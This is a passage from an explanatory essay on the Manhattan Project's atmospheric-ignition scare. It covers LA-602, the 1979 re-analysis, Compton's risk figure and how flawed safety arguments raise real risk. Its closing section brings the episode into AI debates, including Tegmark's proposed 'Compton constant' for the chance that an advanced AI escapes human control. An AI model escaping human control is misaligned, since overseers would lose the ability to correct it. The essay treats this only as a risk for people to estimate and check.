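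The stronger argument covers every bomb, but only the kinds of burning that fit one of the two classes or the analysis of chain reactions. LA-602 had left open the possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some "less simple" way, and the 1979 paper rules this out only to the extent that its categories are complete. The categories are broad because they depend on temperatures and energy flows, not on how the burning starts.

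### Who did the work

Wood, unlike Weaver, was on the distribution list of Batzel's letter. The title page of Wood and Nuckolls (1971), in *Prospects for Unconventional Approaches to Controlled Fusion*, lists him as a physicist in the laboratory's Director's Office. He was a protégé of Teller, who had helped found Livermore.

However, the 1979 paper appeared in *Physical Review A*, a public journal, so people outside this circle could criticize it, which they could not do with LA-602 for its first 26 years. I know of no well-known correction or challenge to the paper's conclusion in the later literature.

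## What existential-risk writers conclude about checking such arguments

The most famous number in the story comes from an interview with Arthur Compton that *American Weekly* printed on 8 March 1959, not from LA-602 or the 1979 paper. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, but that the calculations put it slightly lower. Writers on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers from a collapse, have used the episode to ask how much checking such a decision needs.

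### Compton's three in a million

Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced Compton's figure. LA-602 gives no probability of catastrophe and no way to derive one. Its safety factor of 1.6 compares two rates of energy flow, and converting that into odds requires an estimate of how likely the calculation is to be wrong. In April 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe about the figure through Kurt Gottfried. Bethe called it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

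Compton never corrected Buck's account, as far as Kent knows, so Kent infers that Compton said something like it. If so, Compton thought a three-in-a-million risk of ending human life was about the most the war effort could justify. His memoir suggests a stricter view. In a passage Ord quotes, Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run a chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that rules out any risk. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a real calculation had given a figure just below the limit Compton had chosen. He may have remembered a limit, which he or Buck then presented as a calculated result.

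### Limits agreed in advance

Kent came to Compton's figure through a newer scare. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the RHIC collider, which smashes heavy nuclei together. Some people feared that it could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied with theoretical arguments. They also calculated limits on the risk, using the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars.

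A panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put the risk over ten years below 2 in 100 million and called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive to get up to 120 expected deaths, and doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Brookhaven's reviewers had at first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent criticized it, but he did not know of Brookhaven seeking approval again on the revised assessment.

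Kent's method gives a less obvious result for Compton, because it depends on whether future generations count. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War killed on an average day. Someone who counts only the living could reasonably accept that risk to end the war sooner. Kent thinks future generations should count too. He estimated very roughly that destroying the Earth would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, so the same risk amounts to an expected loss of 300 billion.

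British policy on radioactive waste limits the risk that a small group of people should bear to one in a million per year. Kent calculated that a policy consistent with this limit would keep the risk of killing everyone far below 10^-15 per year, or 10^-22 if future lives count. He did not expect everyone to accept a single number. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate well in advance. Otherwise, the scientists who want to run the experiment choose both the safety evidence and the standard for judging it.

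Experts without a stake can be hard to find. In *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) studied lawsuits against CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a project that involved about half of the world's particle physicists. He observed that every potential expert witness had a stake in the outcome, either their career or the survival of the planet. He proposed that judges who cannot settle the physics examine how the experts reached their conclusion, looking for weak theory, faulty work, credulity and bias. Independent experts were also scarce for the bomb calculations, because much of the relevant expertise was in weapons laboratories.

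### How a flawed argument changes the odds

Even a disinterested expert would struggle to show that a risk is below 10^-15, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

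where P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) the probability if it is flawed. A safety report can supply only P(X|A). When that number is tiny, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the second half of the formula.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a report puts the risk at 10^-9, that it has a 10^-3 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a flaw would leave a 10^-2 chance of catastrophe. Then

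P(X) ≈ 10^-9 + (10^-2 × 10^-3) ≈ 10^-5

which is ten thousand times the reported risk. Making the report's own estimate smaller would hardly help, because almost none of the total comes from it.

A second argument greatly reduces the risk if it is fully independent and equally reliable. The chance that both are flawed is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6, and the total risk falls to about 10^-8. But if there is also a 10^-4 chance that both arguments share a flaw, perhaps because they rely on the same mistaken theory, the risk stays near 10^-6. A third or fourth argument with the same weakness would not reduce it further.

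Ord and his co-authors had some evidence that serious flaws are common. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2% of cases. These rates may not apply to physics, where theories are better tested.

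Ord and colleagues also distinguish between errors of calculation, model and theory. The model was the least certain part of LA-602, because it assumed a flat burning front and a particular list of reactions. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller warned that the air might burn in a more complicated way. The theory, which covered the quantum mechanics of nuclei and the behaviour of radiation, was already well established, and other physicists could repeat the calculations.

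Bethe would have rejected this approach, since he insisted that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities". He was right in the sense that air either can carry a fusion reaction or cannot. But P(A) measures how far someone should trust the argument, and that was uncertain in 1945 whether or not nitrogen could ignite. A claim of impossibility sets P(X|A) to zero but doesn't change the formula's second term, which covers the case where the argument is wrong.

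The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A). Ord and his co-authors admit that nobody has much idea what it was for the LHC. For atmospheric ignition it was probably very small, because only a large flaw in a critical step of the argument would have left ignition possible. An error in the inverse Compton calculation, for example, would not have made it easier for cold nitrogen nuclei to cross the Coulomb barrier.

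### Ord's criticism and the replies

Ord, the philosopher who wrote the existential-risk book *The Precipice*, applied these ideas to the Manhattan Project in 2022. He praised the physicists for taking Teller's worry seriously but objected to the conditions in which they examined it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation received less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The scientists also wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them vulnerable to motivated reasoning. He also doubted that a single nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was sufficient.

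Ord's evidence that such experts can go badly wrong is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. By his account, the designers expected 5 megatons, and the bomb yielded three times as much. They had assumed that only one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute, but the other form, lithium-7, contributed even more. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, yet the Castle Bravo designers made a major error on a problem they had studied for longer and understood better.

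Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares the nitrogen and lithium calculations and is glad that the physicists got the lithium one wrong and not the nitrogen one. The comparison is fair but has limits. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted a best estimate of the yield, whereas the physicists who studied ignition deliberately exaggerated the danger. A threefold error would have eliminated LA-602's margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV, but it would have made no difference at the few keV that a fission bomb reaches, where nitrogen hardly fuses.

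Using exaggerated values protects against wrong numbers better than against missing reactions. If physicists leave a reaction off the list, as the designers in effect did with lithium-7, doubling the rates of the others may not cover it. Ord and his co-authors make the same point when they ask for conservative estimates and also for estimates that would still hold if the theory or model contained an error. LA-602 examined reactions with steam, neutrons and alpha particles, so its list was fairly broad, but the report dates from after the Trinity test.

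*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an online essay, treats the episode more favourably, as an admirable example of care under wartime pressure, because some of the best physicists of their generation stopped to do the calculation and reviewed it together. The physics supports this view because the Coulomb barrier alone provided an enormous margin, and Bethe had already pointed to it in 1942. The essay concedes that Ord may be right that nobody should bet the fate of the world. Whether careful people can adequately check their own work remains in dispute.

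Ord proposed two remedies that would have worked under secrecy. A "red team" could have made the strongest case against proceeding, including the argument that even a small remaining risk was too great. A separate team of atomic scientists could have analysed the problem from scratch to see whether they found the same reasons for thinking it safe. Each would have taken a few theorists some weeks or months. A red team would probably have noticed that nobody had measured the nitrogen reaction, but measuring it would have taken much longer. Zucker's cyclotron at Oak Ridge took about a year to build, and a similar delay in 1945 would have pushed the test past the end of the war.

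Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew almost the opposite lesson about secrecy. In a 2008 blog post, which MinibearRex summarized in *LA-602 vs RHIC Review* (2012), he compared the Los Alamos report with the safety review of the Brookhaven collider. He saw LA-602 as a genuine inquiry, written by scientists for scientists, and the collider review as public relations. He argued that scientists who publicly admit any danger risk losing their funding, so an honest assessment may have to be secret.

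LA-602 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote it after five atomic explosions, when admitting a "distant probability" of disaster could no longer stop the first test, while Brookhaven's reviewers were writing about a machine that had not yet started. Yudkowsky's comparison also leaves out the fact that outsiders cannot correct a secret report they cannot read. LA-602 was declassified, but by the time Kent was writing in 2003, Los Alamos had withdrawn public access to it on government orders, presumably because of security concerns after the September 2001 attacks.

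### How independent was the 1979 re-analysis?

The 1979 paper was the kind of second check Ord wanted, but it came 34 years late and was only partly independent. Although the people and the institution were new, Wood and Livermore both had close ties to Teller, and the laboratory designed weapons for the agency that had commissioned the work. Someone who distrusted the weapons laboratories in 1975 had little reason to be reassured by the choice of Livermore.

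The method was much more independent. The Livermore scientists had nitrogen measurements and computer simulations that LA-602 lacked, and their limit on the temperature of trapped radiation would hold even if the reaction rates were badly wrong. Both analyses relied on the same basic theory of nuclei and radiation, but thousands of other experiments had tested that theory, so a flaw in it was very unlikely.

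Writers on existential risk discuss the value of independent checks, but they have made little use of Weaver and Wood's 1979 paper, the most thorough check of their most famous example. Kent's history of the scare cites LA-602 but not the 1979 paper, *Probing the Improbable* cites neither, and Ord's 2022 section on the episode discusses only the original calculations. Ord's omission is reasonable because he is judging a decision made in 1945.

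The survival of the atmosphere does not vindicate the decision. Even if the risk had been a hypothetical one in a hundred, the atmosphere would have survived 99 times out of 100. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a related gap in the collider safety case. People will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the experiments were, because nobody is left to observe a destroyed one. Later tests and the 1979 paper are good evidence that air does not ignite, but they cannot show that the people who approved the Trinity test had enough evidence at the time.

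### The episode in debates about AI

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Zhao wrote that the project's scientists had thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and had run the test anyway.

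A critic replied in August that Zhao's claim was false because calculations had ruled out Teller's idea before the test. Zhao did name the wrong gas, and the leading physicists believed they had ruled out ignition. But the critic cited LA-602 as proof, and that report did not yet exist when the test took place in July 1945. The episode is poor evidence that people in a race will knowingly accept a serious risk of extinction. It better supports the claim that a race limits who can check their reasoning.

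The episode also shows why one side's caution may not be enough. Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a secret German test would have been just as deadly as an American one. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a fission reaction could be kept under control with certainty.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has used the story to ask AI companies for risk estimates. In May 2025 the Guardian reported, in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, that he and three students had proposed calculating a "Compton constant", roughly the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. The name is unfortunate, since there is no sign that Compton's figure came from a calculation. Tegmark's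 demand is closer to Kent's, because outsiders can check an estimate if the company publishes it with its reasoning.

One objection is that AI has no theory as settled as nuclear physics. Physicists could set an upper limit on the energy released by nitrogen, but no comparable law limits what an advanced AI system might do. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that people often have to act on rough expert judgement, and that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it must be before they can ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against launching it in the cold also had no large statistical trials to rely on, and managers overruled them.

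Price's argument justifies investigating the risk, but it does not make any particular estimate reliable. Without a settled theory, an argument that AI is safe has a high chance of being flawed, and so does an argument that it is very dangerous. Under the formula of Ord and his co-authors, that chance of error should raise a very low estimate of the risk and lower a very high one.
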